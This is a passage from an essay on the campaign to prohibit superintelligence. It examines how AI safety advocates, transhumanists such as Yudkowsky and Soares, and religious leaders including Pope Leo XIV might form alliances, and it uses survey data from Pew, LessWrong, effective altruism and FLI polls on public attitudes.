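The statement's wording allows both transhumanists and theologians to sign it, and they would come into conflict only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Even then, religious people would have some influence, because the second condition requires public support, which a perfectly controllable machine could still lack.

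Money and organisation now flow in both directions between the AI safety movement and religious groups. FLI supports a programme to help pastors, imams and religious educators guide their communities through AI's risks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). Religious leaders also hold their own meetings. Kim, in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, describes a multifaith gathering at the Vatican in October 2025, where participants signed five principles for AI, and a second in Athens the following May. Kim writes that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake", but he presumably means this only for ordinary AI, since he also signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

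The Vatican has dealt directly with AI companies. When Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical on 25 May 2026, the speakers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for studying what happens inside neural networks. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Olah spoke of the ambition, competition and financial pressure that influence developers, and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He hoped the Church would help people think about who gets the economic benefits of AI and how it affects children and jobs.

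Olah and the pope could agree about all of this whatever Olah thinks of uploading or life extension, so his appearance is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic has given up transhumanist hopes. It is better evidence of the pope's approach to AI developers, which is nearly the opposite of Miller's. Miller wants society to ostracise anyone who builds superintelligence, whereas Leo invited a co-founder of a leading AI company to speak beside him. Developers whom the Church shunned would have less reason to listen to its criticism, though a critic could object that Anthropic gained respectability and promised nothing in return.

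### What the surveys show

In 2016 the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,726 American adults about three possible enhancements, including editing healthy babies' genes to greatly reduce their risk of serious disease. Pew measured religious commitment by how often people prayed and attended services and how important religion was to them. Among highly committed people, 64% said this gene editing would meddle with nature and cross a line. Most people with low commitment thought it was no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves.

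Pew's next large survey on the subject, published in 2022, had 10,260 respondents. In it, 56% thought that widespread use of brain chips that let people process information much faster would be a bad idea for society, while 13% thought it would be a good one. Highly religious people were again more likely than others to say that such changes cross a line. Pew described the techniques differently in each survey, so comparing the results doesn't show whether opinion has shifted. The gene-editing question was about preventing disease, so a plan to produce people cleverer than Einstein would probably be even less popular with the devout.

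Rationalists and effective altruists are much less religious than American adults in general. In LessWrong's 2014 survey of about 1,500 readers, roughly four in five were atheists, though fewer than one in ten had signed up for cryonics. In the effective altruism community's 2020 survey of about 2,000 people, 86% said they were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, compared with about three in ten American adults who have no religion. Both surveys are old, relied on volunteers filling in an online form, and included many people who don't work on AI. Still, they show why a typical church member might feel out of place at a rationalist meeting.

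Opinion on superintelligence seems much less divided. *New Poll* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reports that 69% of 1,004 likely American voters surveyed that February wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The pollsters recruited people through web panels and weighted the answers by sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Hardin reports that in the poll FLI released with its October statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

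FLI campaigns for this policy, and its 2026 poll made people choose between pairs of opposing statements, which can make vague opinions look firm. Its president, Max Tegmark, also overstated the October result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% supported the present lack of regulation, but many of the other 95% may just have wanted some rules. Even if support in both polls was ten points too high, most voters would still favour a prohibition. A campaign that asks only for a prohibition could win over most of the public, including many who would refuse to join one that also promoted genetic enhancement.

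### Silence, disavowal or an agreement to disagree

Campaigners could say nothing about transhumanism. PauseAI could do this honestly, because it has no transhumanist aims to hide. Silence would be less honest from someone who hoped that a halt would give humanity time to engineer geniuses and then build superintelligence. A bishop who publicly supported the halt would want to know about that hope, and would have good reason to feel used if he learned of it from a journalist.

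In October 2025, Émile Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, of using warnings about extinction to conceal transhumanist aims. "Conceal" is too strong, since their book's website openly recommends enhancing human intelligence and MIRI has publicly said that it wants superintelligence someday. But not everyone who signs a petition reads the organisers' websites, and organisers who don't mention these aims may gain allies quickly but lose them just as quickly when they find out.

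Openly disavowing transhumanism would reassure more religious people. Someone like Miller could honestly disavow part of it by saying that he rejects the replacement of humanity but accepts embryo screening. Yudkowsky would be lying if he disavowed it, unless he changed his mind. Disavowal would also drive away transhumanists who support a halt, including some of the movement's largest donors.

It is unclear whether campaigners need to reject transhumanism to win the support of its critics. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, attacks Musk and other technology leaders as transhumanists, as Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA* reports. He signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which criticizes people who want to alter humanity. But he, Moore and Kim had already signed the October statement, which doesn't mention transhumanism.

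Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who reject human enhancement can still "shake hands" with them on shutting down frontier AI development, and that the debate over whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized" can wait until the immediate danger has passed. This proposal is honest, because each side knows what the other wants, and it doesn't require anyone to give up a belief. Yudkowsky and Soares would lose only those allies who refuse to work with transhumanists on anything.

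The offer has a weakness, because it postpones the argument about enhancement while the work continues. Yudkowsky and Soares are already looking for people to fund and develop enhancement. If governments halted AI in 2027 and the argument began in 2060, the first enhanced children might already be over thirty. A Catholic who had kept quiet about embryos for the sake of the alliance would have helped win the halt but lost the dispute over enhancement without taking part in it.

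The agreement would be fairer if it covered only the halt. The Catholic could then lobby with Yudkowsky for a treaty on superintelligence and separately lobby for a ban on embryo selection, while Yudkowsky would be free to oppose the ban. Political allies often disagree on other issues. American Catholic bishops, for example, have worked on immigration with the same politicians they fought on abortion. Each side would also have to say in advance what would make it stop supporting the halt.
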